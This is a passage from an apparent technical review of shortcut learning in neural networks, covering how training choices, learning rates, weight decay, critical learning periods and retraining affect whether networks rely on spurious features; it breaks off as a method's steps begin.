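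In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits and had two outputs. One output gave an easy feature, the value of a single bit, and the other gave a hard feature, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The features were statistically independent, and they were equally important to the task because each determined one output. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

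In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that when a network learned both an easy and a hard feature, the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations and the hard one about 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Learning a harder feature therefore does not automatically push out an easier one learned earlier.

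Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first to test whether learning order caused the imbalance. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance. Another reason for the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR by checking for "the first bit but not the second, or the second but not the first", or for "at least one bit but not both". Each method produces different activations, and a regression on the final answer captures only part of them. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to its input bits, so both early learning and simplicity contributed to the gap.

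The pattern is common but has exceptions. When image networks had to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for most variance in those without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers). ResNets, which have such connections, also learned colour first, but shape ended up accounting for more variance. The networks trained on bits ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

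None of these experiments tests shortcut learning directly. The network had to keep the easy feature because one of its outputs depended on it, whereas a network that has learned the core feature can answer correctly without the shortcut. The variance a feature explains also doesn't measure its influence on the network's answers. Shifting the activations along the direction for one feature could reverse the answers about that feature without affecting those about the other. The hard feature required smaller shifts, even though the network was equally accurate on both features.

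### When a retained shortcut does harm

A leftover shortcut margin does not change the network's answers as long as the core feature provides a larger one, but it matters when the core feature is hard to make out. Suppose colour contributes a margin of 1.10, and a smudged digit contributes only 0.8 towards the correct class. If the colour points to the wrong class, the total is −0.3 and the network gets the digit wrong, even though it classifies every clear digit correctly. A test set of clear images would not reveal this error.

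The same margin can also help when the smudged shape points weakly towards the wrong class and the colour is right, because colour then corrects the mistake. On new images with the same 90% agreement, colour corrects more of these errors than it causes if shape alone would be right on fewer than 90% of smudged digits. With reversed colours, it would do much more harm. Qiu and colleagues note that a correlated feature can be benign and informative about the core feature, in which case one may want the network to learn both. They suggest identifying and freezing shortcut neurons to preserve a diverse set of features. If the two features occupy different neurons, reweighting only the last layer can also reduce the shortcut's influence.

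The more serious concern is that a network can more easily return to a shortcut it has retained. In the biography experiment by Orgad and colleagues, refitting just the classification layer on unbalanced data brought back most of the gender bias. Lampinen and colleagues took their networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using a label that both features predicted equally often. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one feature was informative. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one.

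This shows that a later classifier can inherit a preference from the representation, but not that earlier training on the easy feature created it. The easy feature was a single input bit, and a linear probe could read it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. A classifier might therefore have favoured the easy feature even without that earlier training. To measure how much retention adds, researchers would need to compare these networks with ones trained only on the hard feature.

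## Do noise, learning rate and regularisation decide whether the shortcut is abandoned?

Shortcut neurons lasted in Qiu and colleagues' networks but often changed roles in Barsbey and colleagues' networks when the learning rate was high. How a network is trained may therefore matter even when the data stay the same, and according to several studies it determines whether the network abandons a shortcut. These studies mostly test behavioural unlearning on fixed datasets, where a network can also memorise the minority group.

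### Training as a game between examples

Li and colleagues make the most ambitious claim. They argue that full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step on the whole training set, settles on the shortcut, while small-batch SGD settles on the core feature.

They model the training examples as players in a game. An example influences training through its tangent feature, the gradient ∇f(x) that defines the neural tangent kernel. They assume the network has separate core and shortcut subnetworks. At any time, an example follows the core strategy if its tangent feature mainly trains the core subnetwork, and the shortcut strategy if it mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork. The example's payoff is the drop in its loss after an update, and the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads to more examples.

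The payoffs, leaving out a common factor, are as follows.

| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 1 + γS − C | −γ(1 + γS − C) |
| Shortcut strategy | γ(1 − S − γC) | 1 − S − γC |

C and S measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have had. γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the two interfere. Li and colleagues start their simulations at C = 0.02 and S = 0.4 because the network learns the shortcut first. With γ = 0.5, the payoffs are 1.18 and −0.59 for the core strategy and 0.30 and 0.59 for the shortcut strategy.

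This game has two equilibria. If all examples follow the core strategy, one that switched to the shortcut strategy would lower its payoff from 1.18 to 0.30. If all follow the shortcut strategy, one that switched to the core strategy would lower its payoff from 0.59 to −0.59. The payoff is higher in the core equilibrium, but the core strategy is the better choice only when more than 57% of examples already follow it.

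To determine which equilibrium prevails in the long run, Li and colleagues let each example switch strategy at random with a small probability ε at every step. With 10,000 examples, about 5,700 would have to switch at once to leave the shortcut equilibrium, but only about 4,300 to leave the core equilibrium. When ε is tiny, leaving the core equilibrium is therefore much more likely, so under full-batch descent the population is almost always at the shortcut equilibrium in the long run.

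With small batches, an example's payoff depends on which other examples share its batch. If core-strategy examples happen to fall in the same batch, they steer that update towards the core subnetwork and receive a high payoff, even though they are rare overall. In the proof, the core strategy can start to spread once enough examples use it to fill a fixed number of batches, which is three for the payoffs above. With batches of 100, that is 300 examples, regardless of dataset size. The number of switches needed to leave the core equilibrium grows with the dataset, so the core strategy prevails if the dataset is large enough.

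### How much the game can explain

The result depends on strong assumptions. The two subnetworks must already exist, share no neurons and each recognise its own feature, and the connections between them must have little effect in the long run. The two strategies must also be perpendicular, be equally strong and keep the same angle to the updates throughout training. Li and colleagues also assume the rule by which strategies spread, rather than deriving it from gradient descent.

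They tested the assumption of separate subnetworks on a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. They refitted the output layer for each feature with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Three neurons represented the digit and a fourth represented colour. This fits the assumption, but the penalty itself makes such a division more likely.

The theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time as ε approaches zero. In a real training run, about 4,300 examples would not switch at once, nor would 300 core-strategy examples out of 10,000 all land in the same three batches by chance. The proof assigns no penalty to the second event because its probability, though tiny, does not depend on ε.

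Even within the model, full-batch descent does not always favour the shortcut. The proof requires the shortcut subnetwork's lead over the core subnetwork to stay below a limit, although the theorem states this condition with the two subnetworks swapped. In the example, if S rises above about 0.57 while C stays at 0.02, the core strategy needs fewer than half the examples to become the better choice, and full-batch descent favours it too.

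Li and colleagues also prove that more noise from random batches reduces the shortcut subnetwork's final lead. But this theorem requires the core strategy to have the higher payoff when half the examples follow each strategy, and the full-batch proof requires the opposite, so the two results apply to different situations.

Earlier results also suggest that batch noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' derivation, the average gradient still points towards the core feature after the network has fitted the shortcut, so small, noise-free steps on unlimited data would make progress. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that SGD can reach a point where the model misclassifies almost the whole minority group. However, the theorem uses large batches and the paper's additional simulations use 5,000 examples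 per batch, so neither directly tests small-batch noise.

### Batch size and input noise on coloured digits

Li and colleagues' experiments use two-class coloured digits with p = 0.9. Colour accounts for 25.4% of the pixel variance and digit class for 16.6%, which fits with networks learning colour before digit class.

In one experiment, a fully connected network reached 100% training accuracy whether it was trained with full batches or batches of 128. With full batches, the examples' tangent features were still clearly separated by colour, while with small batches they were separated by digit class. Accuracy on new images with the same mix was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones.

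A classifier that used only colour would score 90%, so the full-batch network's higher accuracy means that its answers did not depend on colour alone. Even if all the errors were on minority images, the full-batch network classified at least about 71% of those images correctly, and the small-batch network at least about 81%. Small batches may well have reduced shortcut bias, but the difference is one of degree. Batches of 128 also give the network hundreds of updates per pass through the data instead of one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

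In a second experiment, adding random noise to the pixels increased shortcut bias, and smaller batches reduced it. Li and colleagues model input noise by multiplying the learning speed of both subnetworks by e^(−τt), where a larger τ means more noise. More noise therefore stops learning sooner, before the core subnetwork can catch up with the shortcut. In their simulations, the core subnetwork overtook the shortcut at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8. Li and colleagues assume that noise cuts learning short, and they attribute this to memorisation. A simpler explanation for the increased bias is that pixel noise obscures a digit's shape more than its colour, which a network can average over many pixels.

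Small batches might also create shortcuts. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) examines Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, trained on images with added private content irrelevant to the task. In a small batch, such content can correlate with the task by chance even if it doesn't in the whole dataset. On one dataset, the gradients with and without the added content had an average similarity of 78.4% for single examples and 84.6% for batches of eight. The content therefore affects small-batch updates more, but this doesn't show that the model ends up relying on it.

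### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues provide much broader evidence on the learning rate. They trained several kinds of network on datasets with a known shortcut, using learning rates up to the point where training began to break down. Most networks trained at a constant rate, without explicit regularisation, until they classified every training example correctly. In most of the tests, the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

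The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates.

| Core feature and shortcut | p | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and its colour | 0.975 | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit and its colour | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Left digit and brighter right digit | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photographed object and attached digit | 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
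| Longer and shorter parity | 0.9 | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |

Higher learning rates generally gave better results, and the effect was much larger in the ResNets than in the fully connected network on coloured digits. A Swin Transformer, a large pretrained image model, also improved on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Other settings can affect accuracy nearly as much as the learning rate. In a separate comparison on coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 92.2% by varying the learning rate, 91.2% by varying momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), 90.3% by varying batch size and 89.7% by varying weight decay. Combining a high learning rate with weight decay gave 94.3%. Other settings also reduced shortcut bias, but Barsbey and colleagues call large learning rates unique because they consistently produced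 networks that were easy to compress as well.

One proposed explanation is that high learning rates help a network abandon a shortcut by making its mistakes more confident. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut, so its loss becomes tiny on majority examples but keeps rising on minority examples. Consider a network that follows only the shortcut in a two-class task where the shortcut gives the right label for 97.5% of examples (p = 0.975). If its margins are +1 on the majority and −1 on the minority, the minority contributes about 10% of the total loss. If the margins are +5 and −5, it contributes about 95%.

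This fits the earlier calculation for logistic loss, where the two groups' pulls on the shortcut balance at a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), about 3.7 here. Small steps would approach this value gradually, but a large step can overshoot it, and the minority examples then push the shortcut back down.

In the experiments, networks did better on the test data if minority examples had at some point dominated the loss of a training batch. This correlation supports the explanation but does not prove it. Barsbey and colleagues also prove that confident mistakes can produce much larger gradients for the shortcut part of a network than for the core part. But they assume the core part has already settled and receives almost no gradient from these mistakes, so the proof does not explain how the network learns the core feature.

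Another explanation, suggested by Puli and colleagues, is that large learning rates help by keeping margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by comparing the average losses of the majority and minority groups. On coloured digits and on images with two digits, the losses were closer at low learning rates, so this explanation does not hold for every dataset.

The learning rate seems to matter most early in training. On coloured digits, the pattern was the same when Barsbey and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps. Continuing to train after the network had fitted all the training examples hardly changed test accuracy at either high or low rates, so longer training did not make up for a low learning rate.

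Lowering the learning rate later in training may still increase bias slightly. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) followed a ResNet-110 trained on a biased version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The network exaggerated the bias in its training data most strongly early on and less as its accuracy improved, but the exaggeration appeared to increase slightly each time the learning rate fell.

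### The optimiser can help or hurt

The choice of optimiser has no consistent effect. *The Rich and the Simple* found that Adam resisted a shortcut better than SGD, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that which optimiser resists better can depend on how prominent the shortcut is. With the Muon optimiser, a model learns different features at more similar speeds than it does with SGD. The experiments used MNIST digits with an added pixel as the shortcut.

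When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon and sometimes better than Adam, because SGD tends to rely on the more prominent feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, the shortcut was more prominent and Muon did better. These comparisons use the highest accuracy each network reached during training, so they do not show which optimiser would have the least shortcut bias at the end of training.

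### A different activation function delays the shortcut

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed the network's activation function instead. They trained a network with a fixed activation function, measured its loss on validation data, adjusted the function to reduce that loss, and repeated the process with new random weights. The resulting function can replace ReLU in an ordinary training run.

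Teney and colleagues tested this on images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, both parts always predicted the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. They then learned one activation function using validation data where only the photograph predicted the label, and another where only the digit did. Each function made networks rely more on the part that predicted the label in its validation data.

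With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features, so the benefit depended on stopping early. The shortcut became more important late in training, the opposite of what happens with Li and colleagues' coloured digits. One difference is that p = 1 in this experiment, so no training example contradicts the digit. The method also requires validation data in which someone has already separated the shortcut from the core feature.

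### Does weight decay remove the shortcut?

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions with small weights. It therefore helps a model abandon the shortcut only if the core solution has smaller weights than the shortcut solution.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that it does. In their account, a network first reaches a shortcut solution with large weights, and weight decay then slowly moves it to a core solution with smaller ones. The predicted delay is proportional to

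(1/(ηλ)) · ln(V_shortcut / V_core)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each V is the sum of the squared weights in that solution. Too little weight decay should leave the shortcut in place, a moderate amount should remove it after a delay, and too much should prevent learning.

Their main experiment provides little support for the prediction that stronger weight decay makes a network abandon a shortcut sooner. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs, with the border matching the label 95% of the time, and trained a small convolutional network on them. On photographs without borders, accuracy was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. Weak decay therefore gave the best results, although it should have preserved the shortcut. The delay before the network abandoned the shortcut was also not proportional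 to 1/λ as predicted, where λ is the strength of the weight decay (r = −0.43).

A more basic problem is that the theory is inconsistent about whether shortcut solutions have larger or smaller weights than other solutions. Their weights are larger in the formal definition, but smaller in the explanation of why networks reach the shortcut first and in a later discussion of language models. If their weights are smaller, the predicted pressure from weight decay would favour the shortcut.

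The maximum-margin results for linear models showed that using the shortcut for the majority and memorising the minority can require a shorter weight vector than using the core feature alone. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) likewise links shortcut reliance in large models to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible.

The best evidence for Truong and Truong's prediction comes from a ResNet-18 on the same images. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over each batch, accuracy was 73.9% at a weight decay (λ) of 0.01, 78.1% at 0.1 and 74.7% at 1. Without batch normalisation, accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5%. Moderate weight decay was best in both cases, although this comparison used only one random seed.

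A third version, with group normalisation, reached only 50.5% at λ = 0.1. Its weights had shrunk about as much as the batch-normalised network's, so shrinking weights alone do not show that a network has abandoned a shortcut.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. On CelebA, it fell from 89.1% with the weakest decay to 87.0% with the strongest. Truong and Truong say their theory predicts no improvement on these datasets because the shortcut and core solutions do not differ clearly in weight size. The theory is hard to test if researchers can only establish whether the solutions differ in this way after training.

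In the bordered-photograph experiment, how often the border matched the label mattered more than moderate changes in weight decay. At λ = 0.1, accuracy on photographs without borders was 78.2% when half the borders matched, 58.5% when 95% matched, and 10.2%, no better than guessing, when all of them matched.

Barsbey and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that weight decay can help. Across different strengths of weight decay, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% on coloured digits and from 24.2% to 47.1% on images combining photographs with digits. These ranges show that the strength matters a lot, but because they give only the lowest and highest accuracies, they don't show that more weight decay is always better.

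*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also found that weight decay had a large effect, in networks trained with masks marking irrelevant parts of some images. For four training methods, accuracy depended strongly on weight decay and hardly at all on the share of images with masks. Weight decay made no difference for another method. Weight decay may therefore work best when combined with information about what to ignore.

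### When stopping early helps

Stopping early has a similar effect to regularisation because it limits how far the weights can move. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) compares the two in a theoretical model. It measures whether training one model on both of two groups widens the gap in error between them, compared with training a separate model for each group. This is related to shortcut bias but not the same.

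With strong regularisation or very short training, joint training left the gap unchanged. With longer training or weaker regularisation, the gap widened and then levelled off in models with more parameters than training examples, but narrowed and then levelled off in models with fewer. This may be partly because larger models have more room to memorise exceptions.

However, the division by model size is not a reliable rule for deep networks. In the same paper, the gap narrowed as a convolutional network continued training on coloured digits. Barsbey and colleagues' networks also had far more parameters than examples, but their accuracy barely changed with extra training.

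Longer training can also make a network's answers worse without damaging its features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer. Within the first five passes of the original training, the accuracy measured after retraining was already close to its best. It then stayed roughly constant, even when longer training lowered the accuracy measured before retraining. In those cases, stopping early mainly improved the output layer, not the representation.

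### How this differs from grokking

In grokking, a network becomes accurate on test data long after it has fitted its training data. For example, it may memorise a table of sums and much later start to give correct answers for sums it has not seen. Truong and Truong treat grokking and the abandonment of a shortcut as the same process, with memorisation as the shortcut in grokking.

Shortcut learning partly overlaps with grokking when a network uses a shortcut and memorises the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that such networks had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy for minority groups than for majority groups, and that a small set of neurons was critical for memorising minority examples. If such a network later learned the core feature, its conflict accuracy would rise long after its training accuracy had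 reached 100%, as test accuracy does in grokking.

But unlike pure memorisation, a shortcut works on most new examples from the same source. Qiu and colleagues showed, using online training, that the delay in learning the core feature also occurs without any memorisation. Grokking also requires a late improvement, which Barsbey and colleagues did not see when they kept training networks that had already fitted the coloured digits.

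Weight decay is not essential for grokking either, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model where grokking can occur without it. Whether and when the model generalises depends on initialisation, signal strength, regularisation and the number of examples relative to input dimensions. Near the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit all the training data, its weight on the core feature can approach the desired value while leftover weight on irrelevant inputs still delays or prevents high test accuracy.

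Teney and colleagues give further evidence that the delay in grokking is not inevitable. They trained activation functions to suit arithmetic tasks. On modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, networks using these functions learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay essentially disappeared. But some of these networks lost test accuracy as training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had learned the rule kept it.

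## Does it matter whether the shortcut is present early or late in training

Most of the experiments so far kept the agreement rate constant throughout training. In practice the data often change, for example when a company trains a model on a large collection of images and then fine-tunes it on a smaller one. The one study that directly varied a shortcut's early agreement rate found that later data can override the effects of early training. If early training instead settled a network's preferences permanently, a shortcut would do lasting harm at the start of training and little harm later, but the evidence for this permanent effect comes mostly from experiments without a shortcut.

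### Critical learning periods

Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sight in that eye, and biologists call the window in which this happens a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They first trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the training set), as many as a baseline network trained only on sharp images. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network did not catch up with the baseline, and its final error was up to three times as high.

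The researchers also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The blur did the most damage at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with the Adam optimiser, and at a constant learning rate.

Networks that started on upside-down images, or with the class labels swapped, soon recovered with no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. According to Achille and colleagues, this is because the network learns nothing about real images from noise, whereas it learns from blurred images that images contain no fine detail.

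They traced the window to changes in the network's Fisher information, which measures how strongly its predictions depend on its weights. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the damage done by blur closely followed this curve. Training on blurred images concentrated the information in the top layer instead of the middle ones. If the blur ended early, the network redistributed the information, but the distribution hardly changed after a long period of blur.

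These experiments did not involve shortcuts. The blur affected every class equally, so it did not predict the label, and it removed detail that the network needed for the core feature. The swapped labels are closer to a shortcut that stops working, because the network had to relearn which labels its features predicted, and it did so without lasting damage. If shortcuts behave similarly, the wrong association learned from an early shortcut would be less of a danger than the network's failure to develop other features in the meantime.

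### Competing pathways

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so the model is linear, but its weights change nonlinearly during training. The paper's network has two parallel pathways, A and B, whose outputs add up. Both receive the same input and can learn the same features.

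Suppose a feature needs a total strength S, of which the pathways supply K_A and K_B. If each pathway has D layers that start with equally strong weights, their equations for squared loss reduce to

growth of K_A ∝ D · K_A^(2 − 2/D) · (S − K_A − K_B)

and the same for B with K_B in place of K_A. The last factor is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. With two or more layers, the middle factor gives the stronger pathway an advantage.

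Suppose both pathways start at 0.01, with S = 1, and learning in B is blocked until A reaches 0.1. When the block ends, A supplies only a tenth of the strength required for the feature. But by the end of training, A supplies 55% if the pathways have one layer, 91% if they have two and 98% if they have four. A block after the pathways have learned the feature has no effect, because the last factor is then zero.

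In this model, the window is specific to each feature rather than a fixed stretch of training. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked a pathway in the middle of training, the block affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. The blocked pathway could also still learn afterward. In another simulation, they permanently removed one feature from pathway A, and pathway B learned exactly that feature once its block ended.

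The early block had a lasting effect on where the network stored each feature, but did not change the finished network's output. If p is below 1, a core feature held back by a shortcut has a better chance of recovering than the blocked pathway, because minority examples still push the network towards learning the feature.

A second experiment did produce lasting errors. The task was to fill in the missing entries of a 100×100 table built from a small number of underlying patterns. A three-layer network trained first on a table with ten patterns and then on one with five. With 2,000 known entries, a long first phase left the network with too many patterns, and it filled in the second table less accurately. With 4,000 known entries, it ended up with exactly five patterns however long the first phase lasted. So what the network learned early persisted only when there were too few later data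 to rule it out. Training sets with few minority examples pose a similar problem.

### How fixed is the window?

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to locate the end of the critical period. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Each run started with three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch and dropped to one copy at a different point. Stopping the extra copies at epoch 24 reduced accuracy only slightly. At about the same epoch, the network's weights began to move away from their initial direction more slowly, so a researcher can detect this point during a single run.

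This window serves a different purpose, saving computation, and the extra copies added only about one percentage point of accuracy. Late training still mattered. When Fukase and colleagues cut the data to 1% after the critical period, restoring the full augmented data for the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a permanent window. Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18 and found the same loss of accuracy, but almost eliminated it by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived. In the usual setup the rate falls by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur it is below 5% of its starting value. The longer a network trains on blurred images, the smaller its updates are when the sharp images arrive. Achille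 and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant rate, so the falling rate cannot be the whole cause, but much of the damage was evidently reversible.

Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some classes. The corruption then acted as a kind of shortcut, because it revealed which set of classes an image belonged to. After later training on clean images, the networks still confused classes from one set with classes from the other, but they made no extra errors among the classes that had always been clean. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate helped less here. He did not test whether the final networks still responded to the corruption, so the confusion may reflect poorly learned classes instead of a surviving shortcut.

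### Varying how reliable a texture is early on

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) manipulated a shortcut in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They assigned a texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and laid one texture over each photograph. The object was the core feature, and the texture matched the photograph's class at a rate p that differed between conditions. At p = 0.10 the texture was useless for predicting the class, since with ten classes it would match that often by chance.

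After this early phase, every network trained for up to 48 more epochs on data in which the texture was a highly reliable shortcut. Besides conflict accuracy, the researchers recorded texture choice, the share of conflict images that a network assigned to the texture's class. The figures below are averages over three runs each of a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

| Early agreement rate p | Conflict accuracy before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs | Texture choice before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
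|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Before the shortcut-rich phase, the networks' reliance on texture rose steadily with its agreement rate in early training. One epoch of the shortcut-rich phase removed most of the difference between networks. After 48 epochs, all of them followed texture completely, so what they had learned about objects in the early phase no longer affected their answers. The study did not probe the final networks, so it does not show whether they had forgotten what they learned about objects or had stopped using it.

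An earlier experiment in the same study, on small images of handwritten digits, gave a different result. Each digit's strokes carried a texture, and the networks again trained first at different values of p and then on texture-biased data. After one epoch of the second phase, a small convolutional network that had started at p = 0.25 still classified 63.3% of conflict images correctly, compared with 12.5% for p = 0.75 and 3.2% for p = 1. A small attention-based network reached 95.4% after starting at p = 0.25 and 48.0% after starting at p = 1. These early differences lasted through one epoch of fine-tuning, but the reported results do not show whether they would have lasted through 48 epochs.

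Much of the paper's other evidence does not test whether timing matters. In its frozen-encoder experiments, Park and colleagues only fitted linear probes to already trained image networks, at different values of p. Averaged over seven sets of features, conflict accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.9% at p = 0.10 to 11.4% at p = 1. This shows that a classifier readily exploits a texture that is reliable and accessible in the features. The paper also discusses these results under the heading of early cue precision, but the networks were not trained with different agreement rates early and late, so the results don't show how training history affects reliance on the shortcut.

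### Why early protection sometimes lasts

One likely reason the photograph and digit results differ is how well the networks had learned the core feature when the shortcut arrived. In the photograph experiment, the networks that started at p = 0.10 chose the texture's class on only 6.8% of conflict images, about the rate expected from random mistakes, so they were not following texture. But they recognised just 30.5% of the objects, so they had learned little that could compete with the shortcut.

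The two-feature linear model with exponential loss shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model has already learned the core feature with a margin of K when a shortcut appears that always agrees with the label and is four times as strong in the input. The shortcut's contribution then grows 16 times as fast as the core feature's, and overtakes it after

time = e^K · (e^(17K/15) − 1) / 17

This is about 0.34 for K = 1 and about 2,500 for K = 5. Here gradient starvation favours the core feature, although the shortcut still eventually dominates at p = 1.

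Bias can also spread back to a task that a network has already learned. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on one set of CIFAR-100 classes in which colour was unrelated to the label, and then on another set in which some classes were nearly always in colour and others nearly always in greyscale (p = 0.99). They then tested the networks on the first set, counting how often switching an image between colour and greyscale turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened more often than in networks whose second set was also unbiased. Each set had its own output layer, so the bias must have come through the shared layers.

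Ordinary fine-tuning caused the largest increase in bias. Methods that keep a network close to its earlier state reduced that increase, but they preserve whatever the network learned earlier, including any bias.

Early protection lasted much better in two studies inspired by infant vision. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) trained AlexNet on low-resolution greyscale photographs for 100 epochs, then on full-quality ones for another 100, at a constant learning rate. When images combined one object's shape with another's texture, this network classified them by shape markedly more often than a network trained on full-quality images for all 200 epochs. Many of its first-layer filters also remained tuned to coarse, colourless patterns. Removing the filters least sensitive to colour, fewer than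 a quarter of its filters, eliminated the preference for shape, which links that preference to features formed early in training.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, instead improved sharpness, contrast and colour gradually over the whole of training. They measured shape bias, the share of answers that follow shape among those that follow either shape or texture. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 with ordinary training and between 0.70 and 0.90 with gradual improvement, depending on the schedule. The schedule that gave 0.70 raised accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 65.0%, while a stronger one that gave 0.83 lowered it by about four points. When the researchers applied the same degradations in random order, the network relied less on shape than it did with gradual improvement, so the order contributed.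 This experiment is a weaker test of persistence than Vogelsang and colleagues' because it had no long final phase of full-quality images.

Park and colleagues' finding that degrading the images gave no protection seems to contradict both studies. With degraded images and p = 1, their networks classified 98.1% of conflict images by texture even before the shortcut-rich phase. The results probably differ because their degradation left the texture readable and predictive of the label, whereas low resolution and low contrast hide much of the fine texture in ordinary photographs. Ordinary textures are also imperfect predictors, so shape remains useful after they become visible. In Park and colleagues' second phase, the object added little information about the label beyond what the texture provided.

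Early training can also leave traces that don't show in behaviour. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that when speech models switched abruptly from one language to another, early exposure left lasting structure in them even when they had no measurable skill in the first language. The models' capacity to learn was fixed throughout, so the order of the data was enough to produce the effect. By analogy, a network that has come to rely entirely on texture might still hold some of what it learned about objects.

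### Overwriting and repair

In Park and colleagues' photograph experiment, starting with an uninformative texture did not make the networks permanently resistant to texture, which counts against one kind of early window. The researchers conclude that training has to keep the shortcut unreliable throughout, not rely on a "one-time inoculation".

It does not test the opposite case, in which a network relies on a shortcut early and then trains on data where the shortcut no longer helps. The networks that started at p = 1 went on to train on more data that rewarded texture, so their continued reliance on it is not evidence that early reliance is permanent. The speed at which networks adopted the texture also does not predict how quickly they would abandon it, because the texture was easy to extract and almost always right, whereas abandoning it would require learning the harder feature. *Overwriting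 Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that adjusting the fine-tuning data can overcome a bias acquired in pretraining, which is some evidence that a change of data can undo early reliance.

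## Can later training on balanced data remove the shortcut?

A network that classifies the coloured digits by colour might recover if it trains further on balanced data, in which half the images of each class are red and half are green. Colour then does not predict the class, so a network that relies on it gets half the images wrong. Greyscale images are less suitable because they contain no colour, so the loss does not penalise a network's reliance on it. Studies use both kinds of data, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

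Retraining the last layer alone or the whole network can change the network's answers, but there is much less evidence that retraining erases the shortcut or stops it from coming back.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method they call deep feature reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining. It works as follows:

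1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the original, biased data.
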